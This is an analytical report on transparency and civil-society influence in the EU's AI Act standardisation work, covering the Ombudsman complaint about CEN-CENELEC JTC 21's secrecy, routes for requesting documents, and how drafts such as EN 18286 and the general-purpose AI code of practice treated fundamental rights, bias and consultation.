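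The questionnaire figures should be the quickest to publish, because the Inclusiveness task group has already collected the answers. A full count by employer would take longer. JTC 21's list of experts shows only the national standards body that appointed each one, so CEN and CENELEC would have to ask more than 200 people who pays them.

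## Confidentiality in standard-setting and the complaint to the European Ombudsman

CEN and CENELEC keep JTC 21's list of experts, minutes and working drafts on a platform that requires a personal login, so outsiders cannot check the competing figures on the committee's membership. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the European Commission should not accept this secrecy for texts that will have legal force. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration but made suggestions on transparency.

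### What outsiders cannot see

Committee members can look up one another's names, contact details and appointing national bodies, and can read the minutes, which show who attended each meeting. The public can see the work programme, the committee's website, its newsletter and drafts at public enquiry, but not who proposed a clause, who opposed it or what the working group rejected. Even the measures that the Inclusiveness task group proposed after its 2025 survey are on the closed platform.

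CEPS's commentary *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023) made this criticism before the complaint and before the AI Act became law. It objected that JTC 21 did not share who its experts were or give a clear overview of how it worked.

The confidentiality rules are public, and the European Commission set them out in its reply to the Ombudsman. Part 2 of CEN-CENELEC's Internal Regulations contains a document availability policy. Under section 10.5, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. Under the copyright policy in section 9, experts assign the exploitation rights in their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national standards bodies. Experts may keep using their own contributions if this does not harm the exploitation of the common work. A consumer group can therefore probably publish its own argument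 for a change, but not the draft clause it wants to change.

Participants must also follow a code of conduct, which they see at the start of every meeting. It commits them to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes. For example, an expert who hears a company's employee argue against a stricter test for bias cannot tell a journalist which company it was.

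In January 2025 the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was withholding the minutes and the list of participants because of personal data and copyright. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it also cited CEN and CENELEC's commercial interest in selling their texts.

These reasons justify more secrecy for some documents than for others. Income from sales is a serious reason to withhold a late draft, since a free copy might replace a paid one. It is a weaker reason to withhold minutes, and no reason to withhold who employs the experts who drafted a standard, since people don't buy standards for that information. Data protection covers names and contact details, but not totals by sector. Copyright protects written text and does not extend to facts, such as the number of experts a company sent to a meeting.

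The Commission pointed out that anyone interested can register with their national standards body and ask to take part. Taking part gives campaigners access to the documents but also binds them to the confidentiality rules, so it does little for public scrutiny.

### The argument of the complaint

Corporate Europe Observatory sent the Commission questions in December 2024, received written answers on 8 January 2025 and met officials a week later. On 12 May it sent the Commission a paper it had commissioned from an outside lawyer and requested documents about JTC 21. It filed its complaint with the Ombudsman on 16 July. The complaint had to be against the Commission because the Ombudsman has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC.

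The argument has four steps:

1. Harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice has ruled.
2. The principles of the rule of law, including openness and transparency, therefore apply to them.
3. The Commission oversees the process and plays a central role in it, so it has a duty to make sure that the process respects those principles.
4. The Commission should therefore introduce rules on transparency and balance similar to those for its own expert groups.

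From this Corporate Europe Observatory derived four demands. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, to make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent, to open the minutes and working documents, and to improve the balance of interests. (Its separate complaint about consultants, which Kroet reported, concerned the code of practice.)

The first step rests on two judgments, and the second step goes further than either of them.

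*James Elliott Construction* (case C-613/14, October 2016) arose from a dispute over crushed stone that an Irish builder had bought from Irish Asphalt and used under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The contract referred to a European standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret a text that a private body had written. The Court said it did, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published forms part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. The Court did not have to consider whether the public may read standards free of charge, or who should take part in writing them.

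In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (case C-588/21 P, March 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment, holding that an overriding public interest justified disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. It did not decide whether harmonised standards can have copyright protection, and it dealt only with finished standards that the Commission had already cited.

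Neither judgment establishes that the drafting must be public. The complaint therefore needed a further argument, that people can influence a rule only while it is still being written. The EU accepts this for legislation. The Commission publishes its proposals so that people can object before the Parliament and the Council adopt them, although they have no legal effect until then. Whether the same should hold for a technical standard depends on how far the standard settles questions of policy. Anjinho agreed with the complainant on that point in her opening letter, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that, as well as technical choices, CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of protection for fundamental rights.

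The comparison in the fourth step is with the outside expert groups that advise the Commission on proposals and policy. A 2016 Commission decision governs these groups. The Commission lists their members in a public register and publishes agendas and minutes, with some exceptions. It must aim for a balance of interests when choosing members.

### The Commission's reply

Anjinho opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with thirteen questions. The European Commission answered on 12 February 2026, four weeks after her deadline, in a reply signed by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. It accepted the first step of the argument as applied to standards it has already cited, but not as applied to drafts.

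The Commission argued that *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. This is a sound reading of the judgment. But the Commission also said that it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It would have to refuse only if no other public interest could outweigh that harm, and it did not examine whether the standards' effect on fundamental rights might do so. Instead, it pointed to the public enquiry and to the right of member states and the European Parliament to object to a standard after its reference is published.

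In August 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the responsible department, DG CONNECT, did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held nothing that showed the experts' affiliations. The claim about affiliations is plausible because the list of experts does not name their employers.

The statement about minutes is harder to assess. CEN and CENELEC upload minutes to the platform after each meeting, and five officials in one unit of the AI Office can open JTC 21's folders there. EU access law covers documents that an institution has drawn up or received and has in its possession. It is arguable whether a file that officials can read on somebody else's server meets that test. Corporate Europe Observatory could have forced the Commission to reconsider by filing a formal second request, called a "confirmatory application", but the Commission received none.

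The Commission also told Anjinho that DG CONNECT had held no documents about JTC 21's "ongoing work" at the time of the request. But in February 2025, three months before the request, about a dozen officials from DG CONNECT and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had reviewed and commented on all the draft standards, so they must have had the drafts. The refusal may still have been correct, because Corporate Europe Observatory had asked only for affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, but the Commission's description of what it held was too broad.

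In January 2025 the Commission wrote that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or "the way in which they produce it". Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law. The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete, because it had also mentioned its power to review standards. It then went further than in January, recognising a responsibility to monitor the drafting in detail and to ensure that the bodies' procedures follow EU law. It still regarded the technical content as the standards bodies' responsibility.

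As evidence of supervision, the Commission named seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees compliance with the Act. It also described the February 2025 review, which had found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. It listed several reforms it had made since *James Elliott*, such as a new template for standardisation requests. The list also includes a handbook on standardisation, which is weaker evidence because the cited version dates from 2015, the year before the judgment.

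In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications, but it would reconsider if a finished standard proved deficient. This option gives the Commission real control over the result, but it does not let the public see the process. Anjinho had to ask for the results of the February 2025 review before her staff could inspect them.

The Commission said its expert-group rules would exclude industry, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest and AI providers with the necessary technical knowledge could not do so. It added that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose rules of procedure are an internal matter, and that someone would have to assess how publishing membership lists and documents would affect their business model.

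The reply is least convincing on conflicts of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for consultants to disclose their clients, and none of its four demands would exclude anyone. The 2016 decision also does not have the effect the Commission described, because it requires declarations of interests only from people whom the Commission appoints in a personal capacity to give independent advice. Companies and trade associations can belong to an expert group under their own names. JTC 21 could adopt the same distinction without losing any engineers.

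The objection about the business model is more serious. CEN and CENELEC did not ask to become public authorities, and the Commission depends on them because it lacks the staff to write the standards itself. If the Commission made the conditions too burdensome, they could decline the next request, and it would have to find someone else to write the standards. But this objection applies mainly to the demand for working documents, and publishing a list of employers would be very little burden for the standards bodies.

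### From the April letter to the decision

After reading the reply, European Ombudsman Anjinho narrowed the inquiry. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the drafting and makes the process inclusive, but she was not satisfied on transparency. She noted that the Court of Justice had taken no position on whether there might also be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She considered that question open, although the Commission had treated the Court's silence as settling it.

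She asked for a meeting between her staff and Commission officials before 16 June. She wanted them to discuss whether the Commission has legal instruments to require more transparency from the standards bodies, including under the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, and how the Commission would handle future requests for documents about the drafting.

Anjinho issued her decision on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that she found the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews their standards meaningfully before approving them. She also noted its work to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that transparency matters in every procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law, and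 encouraged the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures. The summary mentions "a series of suggestions" for doing this but does not list them.

Corporate Europe Observatory lost on its charge that the Commission does not comply with the principles of the rule of law, but partly succeeded on the underlying issue. Two days later Anjinho's office announced the decision under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which emphasises the suggestions over the finding. The decision is not an approval of JTC 21's secrecy, because Anjinho was judging the Commission's conduct and could not rule on that of CEN and CENELEC.

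Suggestions are the mildest of the Ombudsman's tools, and the Commission is free to ignore them, but institutions followed 78% of her suggestions and 89% of her proposals, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). These rates may be a poor guide here because they cover all subjects and institutions, and in this case the Commission has to persuade two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. It could write to them, be refused and still say that it had followed the advice. Anjinho had ended another AI inquiry in much the same way in October, by encouraging the Commission to act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

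The Commission's best opportunity to act is the next standardisation request. It could require CEN and CENELEC to include the number of experts by sector in their regular reports, in a form the Commission may publish.

### What to request, and from whom

Regulation 1049/2001 gives every EU citizen and resident, and every organisation with a registered office in the EU, the right to request documents held by EU institutions. It does not apply to CEN, CENELEC or the national standards bodies. An outsider therefore has to ask the Commission for documents that it has received or that its officials have written.

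| Document | Where to ask | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| A cited standard, such as EN 18286 | Commission | Good. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law |
| Reports by CEN and CENELEC on carrying out the standardisation request | Commission | Fair. It receives them, and they describe the process more than the drafts |
| The Commission's own comments on draft standards | Commission | Uncertain. It wrote them, but may object that they reveal the drafts or that its assessment is unfinished |
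| Results of the 2025 survey of JTC 21's experts | Commission, or CEN and CENELEC | Uncertain. Totals contain no personal data, but the Commission may say that it does not hold the file |
| Agendas and minutes | Commission | Poor. It says that it does not hold them and would have to refuse |
| Experts' employers | Commission | Poor, though the inquiry may have changed what it holds |
| Working drafts | National standards body, by joining its committee | Good for members, who must keep them confidential; poor under access law |

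Anjinho asked the Commission for a list of the experts' names and affiliations. In April she thanked it for documents and information it had obtained from the standards bodies for her inquiry, but she did not say whether the list was among them. If it was, the Commission can no longer answer as it did in August 2025. An applicant would do better to ask for the affiliations without the names, which removes most of the data-protection problem.

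Copyright still applies to a cited standard, so access to it does not include permission to republish it. An organisation can read EN 18286 and criticise it in public, but should take legal advice before putting the whole document online.

CEN reports every year on how it applies the 2012 regulation, including its duties to send drafts to the Commission and other standards bodies and to reply to comments. Anyone can read the 2025 report without requesting access. It covers all of CEN's work, so it is more useful for learning what CEN must report than for following the AI standards.

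A request works best if it names a document that the Commission must have created. For example:

> Please send me the comments that DG CONNECT and the Joint Research Centre made on the draft AI standards in the February 2025 review. Where a comment reproduces text from a draft, please remove that text and release the rest.

The second sentence matters because the Commission has to release the rest of a document if an exception covers only part of it. An applicant could also ask for notes that officials wrote after JTC 21 meetings. The Commission may have no such notes, but if it does, it cannot say that they belong to CEN and CENELEC.

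The Commission should answer within 15 working days and may extend this once by the same period. If it refuses or does not answer, the applicant has 15 working days to file a confirmatory application. Filing one is worthwhile because only a second refusal can be challenged before the General Court, which could settle whether minutes on an external platform count as documents the Commission holds. Complaining to the Ombudsman is free, but her view would not bind the Commission.

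National freedom-of-information laws offer another route, because a ministry or regulator that sits on a national mirror committee may hold agendas, comments or voting instructions. The result depends on the country, and either body may raise the same objections about copyright and commercial interests.

Access requests are too slow to help with a draft that is already at public enquiry. If the Commission uses both extensions, the two rounds of a request take 60 working days, or twelve weeks, as long as the whole enquiry on EN 18286. Corporate Europe Observatory waited fifteen weeks for its first answer alone. Requests are more useful for finding out afterwards how the Commission dealt with a draft.

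## Whether civil society changed the AI standards

Much of what consumer, labour and rights groups wanted now appears in JTC 21's drafts, but the public record rarely shows who put it there. In several cases the AI Act had already settled the point, or the Commission wanted the same thing and had more power to insist on it.

### How to judge influence

A claim that a group changed a standard can be checked with five questions:

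1. What did the group want, in words that drafters could have put into the text?
2. Did it make this demand in a dated comment?
3. How did the text read before and after that date?
4. Who else wanted the same change?
5. Who had the power to make it or block it?

Influence is *documented* if a matching change followed a dated comment and either the drafters credited the comment in their records or nothing else explains the change. It is *plausible* if the text matches a group's demand and the group was taking part, but a step in the evidence is missing or someone else may have been responsible. It is *unsupported* if the text does not match the demand or nothing connects the group to the text. A low grade does not rule out unrecorded influence.

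Suppose a consumer group proposes in June that a "should" become a "shall", and the October draft makes that change. If the Commission's reviewers had already asked for it in February, the group's influence is only plausible, because the drafters needed the Commission's approval but not the group's.

CEN-CENELEC's accounts show that civil-society groups took part in work on the AI standards, but not whether the groups changed them. CEN-CENELEC credits ANEC with advocating "clear requirements" in EN 18286, the quality-management standard, but names no clause that changed as a result. Its *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC's task force on AI met on 13 June 2025 to agree on comments on the quality and risk drafts, but does not describe the comments.

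ETUC is cautious about its own influence. In slides for committee officers, published in CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), it called influencing the content of a standard "challenging". It described the right of Opinion as nice to have but with "limited teeth", and said it rarely uses this right. ETUC has about 14 to 17 experts for all its standards work, from face masks to AI. It would need 34 to have one in the national body of every CEN and CENELEC member.

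### The vote that EN 18286 lost

Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286, but the national standards bodies rejected it at the public enquiry. ETUC's February 2026 newsletter reports that the draft failed on both criteria, the number of members in favour and the population they represent. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and the working group planned a five-day meeting in London in early March for people who wanted an answer reconsidered.

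The rejection, whatever its cause, helped anyone who wanted changes. JTC 21 could skip the Formal Vote only after a positive enquiry. It therefore had to deal with the comments before the first edition and then hold the vote, which gave the Annex III organisations a second chance to file an Opinion.

Civil society may have contributed to the draft's defeat. ANEC had prepared consumer experts to join their national mirror committees and had designed its fundamental-rights checklist for comments at this stage. But the newsletter does not name the countries that voted against the draft or give their reasons, so the claim that civil society defeated it is unsupported. Companies may also have objected, for example to the cost or to the overlap with quality systems they already run.

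The national bodies approved a revised text in June 2026. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and its legal effect dates from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

One change made after the enquiry, to the standard's scope, is visible without buying the standard. The scope in the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The later scope, shown in the retailer iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry for the CEN standard, omits "improvement" and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations supplying high-risk systems. The omission may mean little, since the British standards body's description of the published text, BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026*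 (2026), still includes improvement. The addition closely resembles a sentence that JTC 21 had approved in autumn 2025 for its standard on transparency and human oversight. It was probably meant to make the standards consistent, and nothing connects it to a civil-society demand.

### Risk to people or risk to the company

Rights and consumer groups wanted "risk" to mean risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company normally judges against its own objectives. If a bank's software wrongly refuses credit to 1,000 people a year and only ten complain, the harm to those people may pose little risk to the bank's objectives.

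The enquiry draft of EN 18286 matches the position of the 1,000. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its definition of harm includes "interference with the fundamental rights" of a person or group. CEN-CENELEC took these definitions from prEN 18228, the separate draft on risk management, so they also show how that draft treated risk in autumn 2025.

This wording also had sources outside civil society. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk in almost the same words, and Article 9 requires providers to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Product-safety engineers had long defined risk this way too. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the draft cites for its definition of "hazard", defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and harm as damage to people's health, property or the environment. The draft adds fundamental rights to that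 list, as the Act requires.

The same difference ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems. According to Adam Leon Smith, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard, published five months earlier, was not fully aligned with the Act. The European Commission later called the differences "foundational".

Three explanations are possible:

- **Civil society** wanted this outcome and took part in the working group, but no public comment from a group is known to have prompted the Commission's assessment.
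- **The Commission** had the power to decide, because it chooses which standards to cite.
- **The wording of the Act** gave the Commission its reason. Accepting ISO/IEC 42001 would have meant treating a company as compliant with a law about harm to people because it had managed risks to itself.

The wording of the Act was probably decisive. If the anonymous expert who worked in both committees is right, engineers questioned the ISO definition only when JTC 21 had to write standards for a law. Given the same Act, the Commission would very likely have ruled the same way without civil society's participation. The evidence does not support the claim that civil society influenced the ruling. It plausibly influenced the draft's definitions, but probably only slightly. Groups that lobbied for fundamental rights in the Act may have affected the standard more than those that later commented on drafts.

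The drafters of EN 18286 still used ISO/IEC 42001, adapting several of its clauses and copying one on documentation. JTC 21 also held a separate enquiry, open until 12 February 2026, on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without legal effect under the Act. Buyers may therefore see companies advertise compliance with a "European standard" on AI management that gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

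Replacing the ISO approach also had a drawback for civil society. Clause 4.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers the needs and expectations of interested parties, including people affected by a system, whereas clause 4.2 of the enquiry draft covers regulatory requirements. When a provider plans its communications under the draft, it has to consider interested parties' needs only as far as regulation reflects them. The change therefore does little for workers or consumers whose reasonable expectations are not protected by law.

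### Consulting the people affected

Five provisions in the enquiry draft deal with involving affected people. The force of each depends on its verb and on whether its clause is listed in Annex ZA, the table that links clauses to articles of the Act. Only requirements in the listed clauses can contribute to a presumption of conformity.

| Provision in the enquiry draft | Force | Clause listed in Annex ZA? |
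|---|---|---|
| At inception, consider consulting interested parties about fundamental rights | Recommendation ("should") | Yes |
| During validation, consider consulting them again | Recommendation ("should") | Yes |
| When planning the life cycle, consider whether affected people need to be involved, if applicable | Requirement ("shall") | No |
| After release, draw on feedback from affected people when monitoring the system | Requirement ("shall") | Yes |
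| Annex A, a step-by-step consultation process | Information only | No |

A provider could therefore meet every binding requirement of the draft without talking to any affected people before release. After release, it would have to use their feedback, which helps future applicants more than those the system has already rejected.

The non-binding parts are the best evidence of civil society's influence. Annex A recommends consulting potentially affected people directly and, where this is impossible, turning to "credible, independent expert resources, including human rights organizations". The passage closely follows the commentary on Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), although the draft's bibliography does not list the Guiding Principles. Someone who knew the human-rights literature very probably wrote or proposed the passage. That person could have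 come from an NGO, but also from a university, a public body or a company's human-rights team.

The clause on validation may also reflect civil-society influence. Its only example concerns AI that manages or recruits workers, for which it is "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives". This is a trade-union position, and ETUC had commented on the previous draft four months earlier. But the example is not a requirement, despite the word "essential".

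The main alternative explanation is again the Act, whose Recital 65 states that providers should involve experts and external stakeholders "when relevant" in choosing risk-management measures. This could have led drafters to include consultation, but it does not explain why they included the passage from the UN principles or chose workers as the example. Civil society therefore plausibly influenced the voluntary provisions, and the evidence of influence is stronger here than for any other demand examined. The draft did not make consultation before release compulsory, so any claim that civil society won such a requirement would need evidence from the final text.

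The draft is even weaker on whistleblowing. It describes in detail how staff could report concerns confidentially and without reprisals, but it uses the word "can" for the provider setting up such a process. In a standard, "can" expresses only a possibility.

### Testable requirements

The enquiry draft partly addresses critics' objection that a company can follow every procedure in a management standard and still sell a harmful system. It requires the provider to write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and others must be able to reproduce the tests. The drafters made this duty more specific than Article 17 of the Act, which requires test procedures but does not mention numerical limits.

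However, the provider sets the limits. In the hiring example from the first section, the software shortlisted women at 0.6 times the rate of men. It would fail if the provider's test plan required a ratio of at least 0.8, but pass if the plan required at least 0.5. An auditor can check either number, but the draft does not indicate which is right.

A quality management standard could hardly set thresholds, because it has to cover uses as different as exam scoring, credit and medical devices. Other standards, such as prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, deal with technical methods. A group that wants thresholds therefore has to work on those drafts, or on standards for particular products.

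ANEC wanted clear requirements, and so did the Commission, which had criticised the drafts' level of detail in its February 2025 review. In its checklist, the Commission also calls for reproducible tests. Civil society could plausibly have influenced the rules for test plans, but the Commission is the more likely cause because it could refuse to cite a vague standard.

### Bias

JTC 21 has the most freedom on bias, because the Act does not define the term. While the Act was still a proposal, ANEC warned that standards bodies would have to decide what "unwanted bias" means, and it urged civil society to join those bodies for that reason.

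The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, starts from what providers and deployers intend. ETUC's newsletter earlier described it as covering bias "unwanted" by them according to their specification. Its February 2026 edition instead describes bias that they do not intend, in line with their specifications and "within the framework of the AI Act". The newer wording could cover more bias. For example, a provider might not intend its hiring software to disadvantage older women but be indifferent when it does, so the bias would be unintended but not exactly unwanted. The reference to the Act might also prevent a provider from excluding discrimination from the standard by writing it into its specification.

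Both versions are described here from a newsletter's summaries, so the drafters may have changed less than it appears. Equality and consumer groups had reason to want such a change, but so did the Commission, which has to check the draft against the Act. The claim that these groups influenced the change is unsupported for now.

Working Group 3 revised the drafts on bias and datasets at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. It aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June, before their public enquiries. The dataset draft refers to the bias draft for the Act's requirements on detecting and correcting bias, but it also contains an exception that limits when those requirements apply. An organisation that comments only on the bias draft could miss this exception.

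Equinet, the network of equality bodies, has prepared its members to investigate bias whatever the standards contain. Its guide *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025) includes a section on whether standards will decide when AI is "too biased or discriminatory". Much of the guide concerns the technical documentation that providers must keep. A standard that produces detailed records of a provider's tests may be useful to an equality body even if it sets no threshold for bias.

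### Accessibility, children and the risk standard

The enquiry draft's clause on staff competence requires a provider to evaluate how accessibility for diverse users, including persons with disabilities, affects the skills its staff need. The clause does not require the product to be accessible, and Annex ZA does not list the clause. Article 16 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet the EU's accessibility rules, but the Commission's request does not cover that article.

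A note to the clause refers readers to a Canadian standard on accessible and equitable AI. The bibliography lists an access date of 16 September 2025, between the committee ballot in June and the working group's agreement in October, so someone probably added the reference while the group was resolving comments. Civil society may have influenced the addition, since ANEC counts accessibility among its priorities, although the result was only a reference to further reading. The suggestion could also have come from Canadian observers, who attended JTC 21's plenary in May 2025, according to ETUC's newsletter.

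The definition of severity requires providers assessing risks to fundamental rights to consider whether those affected include "persons under the age of 18" and others at disproportionate risk. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children, takes part in JTC 21 and could plausibly have influenced this requirement, but drafters could also have taken the phrase about people under 18 from Article 9 of the Act. Annex A also recommends making consultations appropriate to the age of the people consulted, which is less closely based on the Act and fits the foundation's interests better.

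The definition of severity comes from the risk-management draft, prEN 18228, which matters more for these demands because it will support Article 9 itself. According to the February 2026 newsletter, the draft takes explicit account of the needs of vulnerable people and sets out methods for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also includes consultation with affected people, or with civil-society organisations as their proxies, as one way to verify measures against risks to fundamental rights. Consultation is optional, as it is in the quality draft.

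JTC 21 submitted the 71-page draft to enquiry on 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry, forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. The catalogue of risks that Working Group 2 had set aside seems to have returned as a separate checklist. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public standards portal, lists the checklist among 35 documents that JTC 21 is developing. It is planned as a technical report, which informs users but sets no requirements. The checklist therefore does not achieve the aim of a group that wanted the standard to oblige providers to check for certain harms.

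### Environmental content

The enquiry draft has a clause on environmental sustainability, although the Commission's request does not cover the subject. The clause recommends that providers identify and reduce the environmental impact of their systems over the life cycle and give deployers information about it. Every sentence in the clause uses "should", and Annex ZA does not list the clause, so a provider can ignore it without weakening its presumption of conformity.

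JTC 21 has done more on environmental impact outside the requested standards. It published a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI in 2025. Its project on metrics for AI's environmental impact was still preliminary in May of that year and had been approved by November, ETUC reported. Comparable metrics would help buyers and researchers, but companies would be free to ignore them. The Technical Board's suspension of new proposals could also delay the project.

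ECOS has mostly monitored JTC 21's work, so a claim that it secured the clause or the metrics project is unsupported. Other participants evidently wanted environmental content too, including enough national bodies to approve the project. ECOS could still considerably influence the metrics, because the drafters have not yet decided which stages of a system's life to count. A metric that leaves out training or chip manufacturing would understate many systems' environmental impact.

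### Whether standards bodies should decide questions about rights

Some critics think better participation cannot solve the problem, because a private committee should not decide how far a fundamental right extends. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in standard-setting, where the European Parliament has no veto. Courts decide whether an interference with a right is justified by looking at its purpose and circumstances, which a general test written years earlier cannot take into account.

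Trade unions raise a version of this objection about their own role. In its slides, ETUC says standards should not cover matters that employers and unions, sometimes with governments, settle by negotiation. Its examples include ISO projects on allocating workers and managing their performance. An employer that follows a standard on these subjects might treat the matter as settled, even though its workers never agreed to the standard.

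The case for including rights in standards starts from Article 9 of the Act, which makes risks to fundamental rights part of risk management. For hiring or credit software, these are the main risks, so a standard that omitted them would give engineers detailed instructions only for the lesser ones. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts about high-risk AI, and ETUC's newsletter summarises the agency's report as showing that a rights-based approach is feasible. This is good evidence that companies can assess effects on rights, but it does not establish who should decide which effects are acceptable.

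Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a middle course in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). Standards would require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave the hard ethical choices to local stakeholders, who could use the published results. In the hiring example, the standard would require the provider to calculate and publish selection rates for men and women. Employers, unions and regulators could then argue whether 0.6 is acceptable.

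Like this proposal, the enquiry draft of EN 18286 requires tests and records, but it omits the proposal's public reporting. The provider writes its documentation for auditors and keeps it available to certification bodies and authorities. The draft gives job applicants and unions no right to see it. The draft lets each provider set its own acceptable level of bias instead of having a private committee set one, subject to review by an authority that starts by presuming compliance.

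Laux and his colleagues have the better answer for most high-risk uses. A committee of engineers is well placed to decide how to measure a disparity and how large a sample to use, but parliaments and courts should decide how large a disparity the law tolerates. Where they have not, publishing the figures at least lets others contest the provider's choice. Meanwhile, JTC 21 is moving further into rights questions. It has begun a project on assessing impacts on fundamental rights, and in 2026 it published a standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists.

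### What paywalls and closed records hide

None of the demands examined here is graded "documented", in large part because of how CEN and CENELEC publish their work. The enquiry draft was the first version of EN 18286 that outsiders could read. Comparing texts therefore cannot detect anything that ANEC or ETUC changed before October 2025, and drafters were most open to suggestions in that early period. The comparison also misses changes that civil society blocked. If a company proposed in the working group to delete Annex A and a consumer expert prevented it, the public text would look the same as if nobody had proposed the deletion.

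The final standard is sold under copyright. The free sample in the iTeh Standards catalogue reproduces the 2025 draft, which could be mistaken for the final text. The drafters had to answer 1,288 comments between the two versions, so any of the clauses discussed above may have changed. The most important ones to check against the published standard are the two recommendations on consultation, the duty to use feedback from affected people, the environmental clause and the list in Annex ZA. If "should" has become "shall" in the two recommendations, making them requirements, civil society gained much more than the draft suggests.

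Even then, the comparison would not show who caused the changes. The committee's records contain each comment and its response, but confidentiality rules keep them from the public. National portals show only fragments. BSI's *BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence*, for example, gives a count of 23 comments on the draft, less than 2% of the European total.

Civil-society groups can fill part of this gap by publishing their arguments without the draft text. ANEC's *List of comments 2026* (2026) shows that a basic record takes little effort. Its entries, on subjects such as baby cradles and portable goalposts, give the date, a reference number and often whether ANEC supported the draft. If each entry also had a sentence on the change ANEC wanted, outsiders could answer the first two questions of the test.

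The risk-management standard offers a good opportunity to check whether civil society changed the text. Its enquiry draft dates from May 2026 and the final version is not due until 2027, so a group that publishes its comments on the draft now will have a dated record of its demands to compare with both versions.

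## Whether civil society changed the code of practice

Outsiders can compare the code's three drafts with its final text, but they cannot see why the chairs made each change. This section therefore uses the same grades as for the standards (documented, plausible and unsupported). Civil-society groups made most of the six demands below, and a member of the European Parliament led the one on energy data. Civil society recovered some of what it had lost on fundamental rights in the third draft, but the final text offers whistleblowers and the public less than earlier drafts did.

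### Fundamental rights as a systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Nearly all of the code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to harms that count as systemic risks. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that signatories had to treat as systemic: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and "large-scale illegal discrimination". Signatories could choose to identify others, such as mass surveillance or harm to fundamental rights in general.

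In late November 2024, CDT Europe, a Brussels organisation that works on human rights in technology policy, called the chairs' priorities "backwards" because they put speculative dangers ahead of biases that researchers had already measured. It counted cyber attacks among the speculative dangers, which is harder to defend now that models are much better at hacking. It wanted the chairs to delete "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination, because the first term could lead providers to neglect small minorities and the second could exclude disadvantages linked to income or health, which equality law covers poorly. It also asked the chairs to add invasions of privacy and mass surveillance to the list, and to protect free expression explicitly.

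The chairs kept discrimination on the compulsory list in the second draft but removed it in the third draft in March 2025. Four compulsory risks remained: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Risks to fundamental rights moved to Appendix 1.2, a list of other risks "for potential consideration". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had joined three of the four working groups, called the change "unacceptable".

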